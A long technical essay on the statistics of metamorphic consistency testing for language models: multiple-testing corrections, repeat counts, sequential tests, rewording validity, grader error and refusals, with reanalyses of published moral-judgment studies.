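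Dunnett's test, designed for comparing several treatments with one control, uses the correlation and so detects slightly more effects. Holm compared an improved version of Dunnett's test with his own procedure for nine treatments. The improved version required a test statistic of 2.54 to flag the strongest effect, while Holm's procedure required 2.71. Holm's procedure also works easily with unequal numbers of calls, for which no tables for Dunnett's test existed at the time.

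### Few repeats limit the p-value

Correcting for many tests requires very small p-values, which a few calls cannot produce. The most extreme possible result is a total reversal, where every source answer is "acceptable" and every follow-up answer is "unacceptable". With *n* calls to each prompt, only two of the $\binom{2n}{n}$ ways to divide the answers are that uneven, so the smallest two-sided p-value is

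$$\frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}.$$

| Calls to each prompt | Smallest possible p-value | Most relations for which Bonferroni's method can flag a total reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | None |
| 4 | 0.029 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0079 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.0022 | 23 |
| 7 | 0.00058 | 85 |
| 8 | 0.00016 | 321 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 4,618 |

With 100 relations, the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.0005, so flagging even a total reversal takes at least eight calls to each prompt. A tester who makes only five will never flag anything, and a report of "no violations" will give no information about the model. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict, but with five calls to each prompt it can flag a total reversal only if at least 16 of the 100 relations reverse completely.

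Detecting smaller shifts takes far more calls. Detecting the drop from 80% to 60% with 80% power takes about 80 calls to each prompt for a single test, 190 with Bonferroni's correction for 100 relations and 240 with the correction for 1,000. The number of calls per prompt grows slowly once the suite is large. With more than 560,000 tests, as in *LLMORPH* (2026), detecting a total reversal would take only 14 calls to each prompt.

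Random shuffles impose a separate limit, and reaching 0.0005 takes at least 1,999 of them.

Leaving out the added 1s in the permutation formula is especially harmful when hundreds of relations are tested. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) describes a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles for each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of exactly zero. No multiple-testing correction can remove these, because zero is below every cut-off.

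### Which tests form a family?

A tester who checks 10 relations on 50 dilemmas with 4 models runs 2,000 separate tests. The family is the set of tests over which the tester wants to limit errors, and it should match the claim. If the main claim is that one of the four models violates a relation, the family must include the tests of all four. A company that tests only its own model and makes claims only about that model can treat those tests as a family.

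The choice of correction, and of which tests it covers, can greatly change the result. Benjamini and Yekutieli discuss a disputed study of children exposed to low levels of lead, which had 35 outcomes divided into three groups. A family-wise correction within each group supports six effects, but the correction critics demanded, across all 35 outcomes, supports only two. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure supports nine either way.

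Under that procedure, strong results make it easier to flag the other relations in the family, so the tester should leave out changes already known to alter the answer. If a tester adds 50 such changes to 100 uncertain relations, and all 50 have tiny p-values, the Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off for the next relation is 51 × 0.05/150, or 0.017. Without them, a relation would need a p-value of 0.0005 or less to be flagged on its own.

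Splitting the tests into many small families causes the opposite problem. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that limiting the false discovery rate within each family also limits it overall if the families are large and none consists entirely of true null hypotheses. Metamorphic suites can easily break the second condition. If a tester treats each of 100 perfectly consistent models as its own family, about five will have at least one alarm, and all of those alarms will be false.

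With 2,000 tests, working in levels is more efficient. The tester can first test each of the 40 combinations of relation and model over all 50 dilemmas, shuffling answers within each dilemma, and apply Holm's procedure to the 40 p-values. The strictest cut-off is then 0.00125 instead of 0.000025. The tester then looks for the dilemmas responsible only within the flagged combinations, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

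The second level needs a stricter standard because the same answers determined which combinations reached it. A common correction multiplies the 0.05 by the share of combinations that reached it. If 8 of 40 did, the tester uses 0.01 within each of the 8. If there are too few repeats for this step, the tester can still report that a model violates a relation somewhere in the suite, but not on which dilemmas.

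### Counting the stars in the persona study

Rauba and colleagues recommend Bonferroni's correction when testing many changes to a prompt, but the stars in their table of nine models and eight roles mark uncorrected significance levels. Their paper doesn't total the stars, which appear on 18 of the 72 entries. If no role changed any answers, chance would produce 3.6 on average. Two of the 18 have p-values below 0.001, nine are between 0.001 and 0.01, and seven are between 0.01 and 0.05.

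The Bonferroni cut-off for 72 tests is about 0.0007. At most two results can meet it, those for the comedian role with GPT-4 and with Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives only ranges, so even these two may not meet it.

None of the starred results for medical roles has a p-value below 0.001, so no single result supporting the claim that these roles change the smaller models' answers meets the correction the researchers recommend. Still, seven of the 36 medical entries are starred, compared with 1.8 expected by chance, which is some evidence that medical roles change the answers of at least one small model. However, three of the seven are for Gemma-2-9B, and the roles for each model seem to share one set of baseline answers, so one unlucky baseline could account for all three.

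Chance is a poor explanation for the table as a whole. Seven of the nine models have at least two stars. Even if each model's eight comparisons were correlated at 0.5, fewer than one model in ten would have that many by chance. With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and a false discovery rate of 10%, at least the 11 results below 0.01 would remain significant, because the cut-off at rank 11 is 0.015. The evidence that roles change answers is much stronger than the evidence for most claims about a particular role and model.

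### Retesting the worst flips

A tester with many prompt pairs may want to call each prompt once and investigate only the pairs that flip. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 pairs have 80% approval on both sides and that 100 drop from 80% to 60%. The single calls will produce about 332 flips, of which 288 come from unaffected pairs. Affected pairs make up 10% of all pairs and only 13% of those that flip. If the tester calls the 332 pairs again, about 34% will flip, whereas a list of the "worst violations" from the first round would show a flip rate of 100%.

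The apparent rate falls on retesting because the tester selected pairs that had flipped, and many of them flipped partly by chance. A trustworthy estimate needs new answers to both prompts, because reusing the old source answers would carry over any luck that led to the pair's selection.

Retesting flagged relations also removes most false alarms with few extra calls. The first round flagged 25 of the suite's 200 relations. If the tester repeats the full test on only those 25, with new answers and the same 0.05 cut-off, the retest will again flag about 13 of the 16 real violations and 0.45 of the 9 false ones. About 3% of the remaining alarms are then false, and the retest adds 12.5% to the number of calls. To limit the family-wise error rate, the tester can apply Holm's procedure to the retest with 25 tests instead of 200, provided the decision uses only the new answers.

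Terragni's group reran failed tests ten times each. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs and 28% failed in all ten. The group concludes that the violations are not artifacts of randomness. For tasks with two possible answers, this is good evidence about the tests that always failed, because noise alone can't produce a flip rate above 50% and would cause ten failures in a row less than 0.1% of the time. The evidence is weaker for free-text answers, where two runs of the same prompt may rarely match. The remaining 38% of the tests failed in half the runs or fewer, so a single result was unreliable for many of the original failures.

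### Repeating until the result is significant

Retesting produces too many false alarms if the tester keeps adding calls to the old data and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. For a harmless rewording, checking once gives a false alarm at most about 5% of the time. Checking at ten evenly spaced points raises the chance to about 19%, and with no limit on the number of calls, a false alarm is eventually certain.

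Testers have good reasons to want to stop early. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) calculates that testing one model on 200 tasks, with 1,000 items each and five repetitions, takes a million calls, and raises the question of whether evaluations use more computing than the statistics require. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) notes that testers routinely stop paid evaluations early because the budget runs out, the provider withdraws the model or interim results are in, which invalidates ordinary fixed-size tests.

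Sequential tests let the tester check the results after every call. One kind treats the test as a series of fair bets against the null hypothesis. The tester runs the two prompts in pairs, in random order, and counts only the disagreements, as in McNemar's test. If the rewording has no effect, both directions of disagreement are equally likely. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the rewording lowers approval. Each disagreement multiplies the stake by 1.5 if the source answer is "acceptable" and the follow-up "unacceptable", and by 0.5 if the reverse is true. The average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1, so the tester has no expected profit when the rewording has no effect.

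The running stake is an e-process. Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains, guarantees that the probability of the stake ever reaching a value *c* is at most 1/*c*, however long the test goes on. The tester can therefore declare a violation at the 0.05 level once the stake reaches 20, as *CELEUS* (2026) does for other language-model evaluations. To detect shifts in either direction, the tester keeps a second stake, bet on a rise, and declares a violation when either stake reaches 40.

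In the running case, the first stake reaches 40 after a little over 80 pairs on average, about the number of calls the ordinary test needs for 80% power. Sequential testing saves calls mainly when the shift is larger than expected. If approval fell from 80% to 20%, about 17 pairs would be enough. Bonferroni's correction also works here, raising the required stake to 8,000 for 200 relations, and the running case then takes nearly 200 pairs.

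*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the idea to audits in which the results so far determine what to test next. An auditor who finds a suspicious group of prompts could then test it more heavily while still controlling false alarms.

A low stake does not show that a relation holds, for the same reason that a large p-value doesn't. A test that stops on a success also tends to overestimate the shift, because a run of chance disagreements makes it stop sooner. A tester who wants to compare the shift with an equivalence margin should estimate it from a fixed number of new calls.

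## Could the rewording or the grader have caused the difference?

Repeated calls and corrected p-values guard against false violations caused by chance, but not against those caused by a faulty test. If the follow-up prompt means something different from the source prompt, a consistent model may be right to change its answer, and more calls will only confirm the change. When the model answers in free text, a grader, usually another language model, sorts the answers into verdicts. If the grader judges the answers to one prompt more strictly than the answers to the other, the tester will see a shift in approval that did not happen.

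### Rewordings that change the meaning

Terragni's group ran 560,000 tests with a tool called LLMorph, and the results give an idea of how often the rewording is at fault. The group collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier papers and tested 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating the mood of a text, and naming how two people or things are related. The average failure rate was 18%, but it ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the metamorphic relation.

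*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* is inconsistent about its hand check of the violations. The introduction gives 937 violations and a "true positive (FP) rate of around 60%", so it is unclear whether 60% were real faults or false alarms. The results section reports that 62% of 967 violations were genuine. The higher count fits the design, since the researchers drew three violations from each of 324 combinations of model, task and relation, for a maximum of 972. Each combination contributed equally, however often it failed, so the share of all violations that were genuine may not be 62%.

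| Finding of the hand check | Example | Share that failed in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine fault | A paraphrase changed the verdict on whether one sentence follows from another | 21% |
| The rewording changed too much or too little | "capital" became "apitpul" | 46% |
| The software compared the outputs wrongly | "Son" and "successor" counted as different answers about Charles I and Charles II, though both are correct | 0–11% |

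Bad rewordings were the most common cause of false alarms. Errors in comparing answers mainly affected tasks with free-text answers. In question answering, for example, 31% of the false alarms arose because the software treated "unknown" and a similar reply as different. The task with three fixed labels had no comparison errors, which is another reason to ask for a one-word verdict on a dilemma.

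The group reran only the 99,099 tests that had failed, so we don't know how many of the passing tests would have failed on another try. The reruns also did little to separate genuine faults from false alarms, since 21% of the genuine faults and 23% of the false alarms failed all ten times. If 62% of all the violations are genuine, then about 60% of those that fail every time are too. An invalid rewording gives even a perfect model a reason to answer the reworded prompt differently from the original on every call, so it fails more reliably than a genuine fault does.

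A few invalid rewordings can also produce a significant result for a whole suite. Suppose 25 of 500 follow-ups accidentally change the dilemma and move approval by 60 points, while the other 475 have no effect. The average excess disagreement is 0.05 × 0.6², or 1.8 points. Real shifts with a spread of 15 points across all 500 dilemmas would give 2.25 points.

### Auditing the pairs

People should therefore check the pairs against written rules about what counts as a change of meaning. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) has a good set. Under its rules, native speakers had to reject a paraphrase if it flipped a negation, changed a number, name, tense or modality ("may" for "must"), reversed a comparison, swapped the subject and object, or otherwise added to, dropped or weakened the claim. They were not to reject one for differences in style or word order alone. The reviewers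 rated naturalness separately and earned $125 to $200 per 200 pairs. At that rate, checking 500 follow-ups would cost roughly $300 to $500, though long dilemmas would take more time than sentences.

The reviewers should not see the model's answers. A reviewer who knows that a rewording reversed the verdict may look harder for a difference in meaning and find one, which would excuse the model. For the same reason, the tester should audit all the pairs or a random sample of them, not just the ones that failed. The reviewers in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* found the core conflict intact in all 100 rewordings they checked, but that result is still compatible with up to about 3% of all the rewordings being invalid.

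Software can remove some of the bad pairs before people see them. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses a model that judges whether one text follows from another, and requires each version to follow from the other. Checking only that the rewording follows from the original would miss lost context. "You lied to a friend" follows from "You lied to a friend to spare their feelings", but not the reverse, and the missing motive could easily change a moral verdict. The paper adds a separate measure of naturalness because such models often accept ungrammatical text.

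### One sentence or the whole relation?

A language model that writes rewordings also samples its output at random, so a second request would have produced a different sentence, perhaps with a different effect. Suppose that reordering the clauses of the friend's question lowers approval by 5 points on average across all natural reorderings, with a standard deviation of 10 points between sentences. One reordered sentence may then lower approval by 20 points. A thousand calls will measure that sentence's effect very precisely, but it is still four times the average effect of the relation being tested.

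Researchers who treat the sentences in their experiment as the only ones of interest can mistake a quirk of those sentences for a general fact. Psychologists call this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies the idea to tests of language models and traces it to a 1973 paper by Clark. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) makes the same criticism of studies that take a single answer as typical of a prompt.

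The tester needs several independently written rewordings of the same dilemma to attribute the difference to the relation. The table divides 100 follow-up calls among these rewordings, using the standard deviation of 10 points and an average answer variance of 0.2. It leaves out the error in the source's approval rate.

| Rewordings × calls to each | Standard error of the relation's average effect, in points |
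|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 11.0 |
| 5 × 20 | 6.3 |
| 10 × 10 | 5.5 |
| 20 × 5 | 5.0 |

With a single rewording, the standard error would stay at 10 points or more even with unlimited calls. Using five rewordings achieves most of the improvement, and each additional one needs its own audit.

In a suite of 500 dilemmas, each with its own rewording, the effects of chance differences in wording largely average out, as Terragni's group argues in defence of its design, but the effects of changes that the rewording model makes consistently do not. For example, if it makes every rewording a little more formal, the average shift will include the effect of formality. The tester can check for this by getting some rewordings from another model, a person or a fixed rule. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the general point that averaging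 reduces the error from items, prompt variants and repeats, while the effect of a fixed choice, such as the scoring method, remains.

Hermes 2 wrote LLMorph's more complex rewordings and was also one of the models tested, which the LLMorph paper acknowledges as a possible source of bias. Hermes 2 failed more often than GPT-4 (21% against 14%), so being tested on its own rewordings gave it no obvious advantage. But GPT-4 also answered more of the original questions correctly, so the comparison can't rule out such an advantage.

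*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used five generated paraphrases per question and drew one version of each question at random. Neither the first paraphrase nor the fifth gave consistently higher scores, which is some evidence that the order in which paraphrases are written doesn't matter. *Brittlebench* (2026) also alters each item in several ways, and divides the variance in scores among items, wordings and runs. It treats its figure for wording as an upper limit because that figure can still include noise between runs.

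The tester should write the rewordings once, save them, and send each one to the model repeatedly. If the software writes a new rewording for every call, opposite effects cancel out. For example, if half of the rewordings raise approval from 80% to 95% and the other half lower it to 65%, the pooled answers show 80% approval and no excess disagreement.

### Random errors by the grader

A grader that makes mistakes at random lowers self-agreement and cross-agreement together. If it reverses a share *e* of the verdicts, whichever prompt they came from, a true approval rate *p* becomes

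$$e + (1-2e)\,p.$$

| Verdicts reversed | Measured approval | Average self-agreement | Cross-agreement | Raw flip rate | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% → 60% | 60.0% | 56.0% | 44.0% | 4.0 |
| 10% | 74% → 58% | 56.4% | 53.8% | 46.2% | 2.6 |
| 20% | 68% → 56% | 53.6% | 52.2% | 47.8% | 1.4 |

A less accurate grader raises the raw flip rate but shrinks the measured effect. If the grader reverses 10% of verdicts, detecting the shift takes about 130 calls to each prompt instead of 80. These errors can hide a violation but can't create one if the tester grades every repeat separately, so that the noise floor includes the grader's noise. A noise floor measured on one-word verdicts would be too low for graded free text.

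A grader's noise depends on the task and the temperature. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model score 30 responses for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user, five times at each of three temperatures. On a scale from −10 to 10, the standard deviation of a response's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The ranking of the responses was about equally accurate at all three temperatures (its correlation with the intended order stayed near 0.88), but this was an easy test because the researchers had prompted a model to make the responses strongly sycophantic, neutral or strongly the opposite. At 0.5, at least half of the responses got the same score every time, so the noise was concentrated in the rest.

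*Rating Roulette* (2025) found much more noise on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers. Even the most consistent grader gave the same judgment in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases. But *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) reports that drawing new answers produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as regrading the same ones. It recommends spending the budget on more answers, though it used a panel of graders, and a single grader may well be noisier.

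The tester can measure the grader's noise by saving the answers and grading them again. If the grader reverses 10% of verdicts at random each time, the two gradings will disagree on 18% of answers. Regrading does not reveal mistakes that the grader makes every time, which is why *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports graders' consistency separately from their agreement with people.

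### Rephrasing the instructions to the grader

The wording of the grading prompt matters too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested five models as graders with five versions of each grading prompt, at a temperature close to zero. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, fell from 0.89 for identical runs to 0.24 when the wording changed. The paper's breakdown by type of judgment gives a higher average, 0.40. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but the 0.24 may include disagreement between the models. Ten people who worked from the same rephrased instructions reached 0.80.

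Even 0.40 is a steep fall, but it is about the same as the 0.39 that the graders reached with a fixed prompt at a temperature of 0.7, so ordinary sampling can cause as large a drop as rephrasing. Some of the rephrased prompts may also have changed the question. One version asks whether a response is "understandable", and another asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", which sounds like a stricter standard. When reviewers rated whether the paired prompts required the same task, the average score was only 76 out of 100. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that a fully reworded grading prompt is a new measuring instrument that needs its own check.

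A metamorphic test should use the same grader and grading prompt for both sets of answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* that graders classified answers with 96.5% accuracy on average, but detailed instructions lowered their leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching grader models changed it by up to 56.1 points. A tester who compared new follow-up answers with source answers that an older model had graded could easily mistake a difference in leniency for a violation.

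### Errors that depend on the wording

A fixed grader can still make more errors on answers to one prompt than on answers to the other. Suppose 80% of the model's answers approve of the friend's lie under both wordings, but its answers to the reordered question begin with a long discussion of feelings. The grader classifies every source answer correctly but marks a quarter of the follow-up's approvals as disapprovals. Measured approval is 80% on the source and 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% on the follow-up, as in the running case. Repeated sampling will reproduce the shift, and so will regrading if the grader misclassifies the same answers each time.

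This grader is right about 90% of all answers, but so is a grader that reverses 10% of verdicts at random, which creates no false shift. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) therefore recommends checking whether the grader gets the difference between conditions right, rather than its overall accuracy. Epidemiologists call this problem differential misclassification, which occurs when a medical test has different error rates in the groups being compared.

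Blind grading prevents the prompt's wording from influencing the grader directly. The tester mixes the two sets of answers in random order and hides which prompt each came from. If the grader needs to see the question, it should get the same version every time. Differences in style between the two sets can still bias the grader, so people also need to label a sample from each set as a check, without knowing which prompt the answers came from.

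Those labels show how often the grader recognises a true approval (its sensitivity, *s*) and a true disapproval (its specificity, *c*). From the measured approval rate *m*, the tester can then estimate the true rate:

$$p = \frac{m + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses these two quantities to correct single scores. In a comparison, the tester has to estimate them separately for each prompt. For the follow-up here, *s* is 0.75 and *c* is 1, so the formula gives 0.6/0.75 = 80%, which is the correct value.

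The correction needs many labels. With 50 labelled follow-up answers, 40 of them true approvals, the estimate of *s* is so rough that the corrected rate is uncertain by about 14 points either way, even with unlimited calls to the model. In the case study in *Validating the Comparison*, the correction moved the result in the right direction, but the interval was too wide for the correction to replace direct human ratings of the pairs. More elaborate corrections can work. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that tests combining many machine grades with a smaller set of human labels kept false alarms at the intended rate on real grades from four datasets.

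Human labels are also imperfect. The *Fragility* study checked 100 free-form answers, deliberately including many ambiguous ones. Agreement was only 66.1% with five possible verdicts, but 88.7% when the only question was whether the narrator was to blame. A tester can reduce grading errors by using fewer and clearer verdicts, but will then miss finer shifts.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

Some calls produce no verdict because the model declines to judge, runs out of space or ignores the required format. Many testers drop these replies, but dropping them can hide a difference or create one. The table shows three possible sets of 100 answers to the friend's question.

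| Prompt | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Refusal | Approval after dropping refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| Follow-up A | 60 | 15 | 25 | 80% |
| Follow-up B | 80 | 0 | 20 | 100% |

Dropping the refusals makes follow-up A look identical to the source, even though a quarter of users get no verdict. It also makes follow-up B look 20 points more approving, even though the same number of users are told the lie is acceptable. Counting refusal as a third answer fixes both problems and gives a total variation of 25 points for A and 20 for B. The tests for more than two possible answers apply unchanged.

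Dropping replies also affects results in real data. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) had models sort documents into sixteen categories under three prompts. The software could not read Mistral 7B's replies for 2,771 of 38,377 documents. Removing those documents, instead of counting the replies as errors, widened the model's gap between two of the prompts from 2.40 to 2.90 points.

Refusals depend on how the question is asked. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) classified all 11,528 responses from eight models before scoring any, treating refusals as evidence rather than missing values. When the questions asked models to state an exchange rate between outcomes, 8.6% of responses were refusals and 71.9% were valid. When the questions were qualitative, 92.3% were valid.

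Testers can misidentify refusals. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) searched for phrases such as "I can't" and found that its pattern missed answers with a curly apostrophe. Such a search would also mistake "I can't see anything wrong with that lie", which is a verdict, for a refusal. The paper also treats explanations shorter than 50 characters as refusals. If a tester applied that rule to the verdicts themselves, it would discard every one-word verdict.

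Format failures differ from refusals because the model may have reached a verdict that the software couldn't read. The tester can first try to recover the verdict, for example by allowing longer answers or fixing the pattern used to extract it. Some studies then fill in the verdicts that are still missing. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, excludes missing answers from its main analysis and checks the result by replacing them with the most common answer to the same item. This check is useful, but it makes the model look more consistent than it may be.

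Worst-case limits on the change in approval require no assumptions about the missing verdicts. Suppose that out of 100 source answers, 76 approve, 19 disapprove and 5 are unreadable, while out of 100 follow-up answers, 72 approve, 18 disapprove and 10 are unreadable. If all the unreadable answers were approvals on the source and disapprovals on the follow-up, approval would fall by 9 points, from 81% to 72%. In the opposite case, it would rise by 6 points, from 76% to 82%. The limits are 15 points apart, which is the sum of the two missing rates. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation affect a model's judgments, calculates such limits but calls both extremes implausible, since every missing answer would have to favor the same conclusion. The limits are also of little use when many answers are missing. Claude Opus 4.6 gave unreadable answers in 22.3% of that study's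 calls, and the same rate on both prompts would put the limits about 45 points apart.

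## What do published tests show once self-disagreement is counted?

Most published tests don't include enough repeats to correct their flip rates fully, but some report figures that allow a partial correction. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. They asked four models, all run at a temperature of 0.4, to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or to answer that they needed more information.

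Each model judged every original post three times and each of its eleven rewordings once. Three of the rewordings were surface edits, such as changing the weather or removing a background sentence. Two changed the point of view to a neutral first or third person. The other six added a persuasive sentence, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". On a sample of 100 original posts, the researchers also changed the protocol (the instructions for giving a verdict), either by asking for the explanation before the verdict or by moving the instructions to the system prompt.

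| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion | Explanation first | System prompt | Stated noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 21% | 39% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 13% | 11% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 27% | 19% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 30% | 21% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 8.3% |

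The researchers conclude that flips after surface edits are largely within the noise floor of 4% to 13%. But that range covers four models, and GPT-4.1 and Claude each flipped more often than its own reported floor.

### Surface edits and the matching floor

The comparison also mixes two statistics. A flip means that one run on the reworded post differed from the majority of three runs on the original. The stated noise floor instead counts posts on which those three runs were not unanimous, which gives a higher number for the same noise.

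With two possible verdicts, the matching floor is one-third of the stated floor if the model rarely gives its minority verdict, and two-thirds if it splits 50–50. The stated 8.3% therefore becomes roughly 2.8% to 5.5%, which is below the 7.5% flip rate for surface edits. The paper doesn't give a matching floor, so this range is recalculated from its published averages.

The limits change somewhat because the models had five verdicts to choose from. A model that picked evenly among all five would depart from its own three-run majority 80% of the time, and its three runs would disagree 96% of the time. The ratio of those two rates is five-sixths, which would put the floor at 6.9%, still below 7.5%. Few posts can have been that close to an even split, since the researchers excluded only 40 for having three different verdicts.

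However, the average entropies from the researchers' separate sample of 200 posts suggest more noise. Each average is consistent with a range of floors. The floor is lowest if dissent is rare on every post and highest if verdicts split evenly on a few posts and are unanimous on the rest. Both conversions in the table assume two verdicts per post.

| Model | Flips after surface edits | Matching floor from the three runs | Matching floor from the entropy |
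|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 1.3–2.6% | 1.9–5.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 2.1–4.1% | 2.4–6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 3.3–6.5% | 4–11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 4.5–8.9% | 7–19% |
| All four | 7.5% | 2.8–5.5% | 4–11% |

The two sources of data don't agree well. DeepSeek's entropy of 0.157 implies that three runs should disagree on at least a fifth of the posts, but the researchers report 13.4%. The 200 posts may have been harder than average, or conditions may have differed between the two sets of runs.

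GPT-4.1 flips more often than noise alone would explain on either estimate, and so does Claude, by a narrow margin. DeepSeek's flips could all be noise, and so could Qwen's if the entropy figures are right. The claim that flips from surface edits stay within the noise floor is therefore probably wrong for GPT-4.1 and Claude, and unproven for the others. The researchers' practical conclusion that surface edits matter little is better supported, because even for GPT-4.1 they add at most about six flips per hundred posts.

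### What changed along with the point of view

The point-of-view result holds after the correction. Every model's flip rate is well above its stated floor, and DeepSeek's 27.0% exceeds even the 19% at the top of the entropy range. Noise can't explain flips this frequent, but the change of narrator may not explain them either.

The prompt for the original posts named the forum, asked whether the poster was "the asshole" and offered the forum's abbreviations, such as "NTA" for "Not the Asshole". The prompt for the retold posts left out the forum, asked a different question and offered labels such as "Not_At_Fault" or "Others_At_Fault". A model that has read many threads from the forum may associate "NTA" with the way its members vote. The 24.3% therefore combines the effects of the narrator, the missing forum and the new labels. Judging the original posts with the new labels would show how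 much the labels contribute.

The retelling can also change relevant facts. In one published example, about whether to keep a gaming chair, "my ex" became "their partner". That change could affect who is to blame even if the core conflict stays the same.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also report that 37.9% of the posts kept their verdicts under surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. Noise alone would have flipped some of these posts, because each post got eight point-of-view judgments, two from each model. If noise gave each judgment a 4% chance of flipping, about 28% of posts would show at least one flip. Posts that kept their verdicts through twelve surface judgments are steadier than average, so noise should flip a smaller share of them, though still some.

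The persuasion results don't depend much on the floor, because the researchers also report how the verdicts shifted on average. Noise moves verdicts in both directions and largely cancels out over nearly 12,000 judgments per rewording. Blame for the narrator rose by 4.3 percentage points when the narrator mentioned that other people disapproved, and by 1.9 points when the narrator claimed to have done nothing wrong. Both shifts are several times larger than chance would produce. But the added sentences give the model new information, so a changed verdict is not necessarily a fault.

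### Changes to the instructions

The researchers call protocol choices the strongest influence on verdicts, but they did not measure a noise floor on the sample they used. They picked 25 posts for each of four verdicts, using the verdicts from GPT-4.1's first run. In the full dataset, the models blamed only the other party in 55.6% of judgments, and those verdicts were by far the most stable. The balanced sample contains many more posts where everyone or no one is at fault, and verdicts on these posts flip most often. Its noise floor is therefore probably well above 8.3%, which makes its flip rate of 22.5% hard to compare with a rate of 7.5% or 24.3% on the full dataset.

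Choosing posts by a single run of GPT-4.1 also selects some of that model's unusual verdicts, which are likely to change in any later run. This probably explains only a small part of GPT-4.1's 39% flip rate when the instructions moved to the system prompt, because that rate is ten times the model's stated floor. Claude's rates of 11% and 13% are much weaker evidence, because with 100 posts each is uncertain by six or seven points either way, and noise on this sample could account for much of both.

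The paper describes the instructions in the system prompt as identical to the originals, but the printed prompts differ. For example, the original definition of "no one is at fault" includes "Nobody needs to be held accountable", which the system-prompt version omits. Some of the flips may therefore come from the new wording rather than the new position.

In a third protocol, the researchers sent only the post, with no instructions, and had GPT-4.1-mini sort the free-form replies into the five verdicts. The flip rate rose to 55%, but the grader agreed with the two human raters on only 47.5% and 55.9% of the replies they checked, so grading error could account for much of the 55%. The share of replies that blame only the narrator also fell, from 38.2% to 9.2%. This is more convincing evidence of a change, although the grader classified far more replies as giving no verdict than the human raters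 did.

The researchers then tested whether models that reason at length are less sensitive to the protocol. All three structured protocols gave the same verdict on 69.2% of posts for Claude with extended thinking and on 67.8% without it. For DeepSeek, the figures were 61.3% with reasoning and 58.6% without. Sampling error could explain both differences. Without repeats, the figures also can't show whether reasoning changed the noise, the effect of the protocol, or both in opposite directions.

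### Does indecision predict flips?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that posts with high entropy flip more often. They calculated entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against run 1, so that one odd verdict could not raise both. The correlations range from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek in the text, but from 0.37 to 0.71 in the abstract, and the researchers don't explain the discrepancy. The lower figures are safer to use because the researchers describe how they obtained them.

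The researchers think rewordings tip ambiguous cases one way or the other. But a post that splits a model's verdicts will produce flips even without rewording, so some correlation is inevitable. Their fitted curves let us estimate how much of the pattern comes from noise.

| Entropy of the original post | Predicted flip rate after rewording | Disagreement between two runs of the original, with two verdicts |
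|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15–25% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 35–55% | 45% |

Noise explains very little of the flipping on steady posts but could explain nearly all of it on ambiguous ones. If the dissenting verdicts are spread over more than two categories, the 45% falls to roughly 30%, which leaves more room for an effect of rewording. Either way, if both versions of an ambiguous post are equally noisy, rewording can add at most about 10 points, because two runs agree only 55% of the time. The correlation therefore shows that undecided models flip more, but not that wording affects them more.

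The flips are concentrated in some posts. After surface edits, 59% of the posts had no flips in any of their twelve judgments, whereas only 39% would have had none if every judgment had the same 7.5% chance of flipping. Differences in noise between posts would produce such a concentration, and so would the shared baseline verdict.

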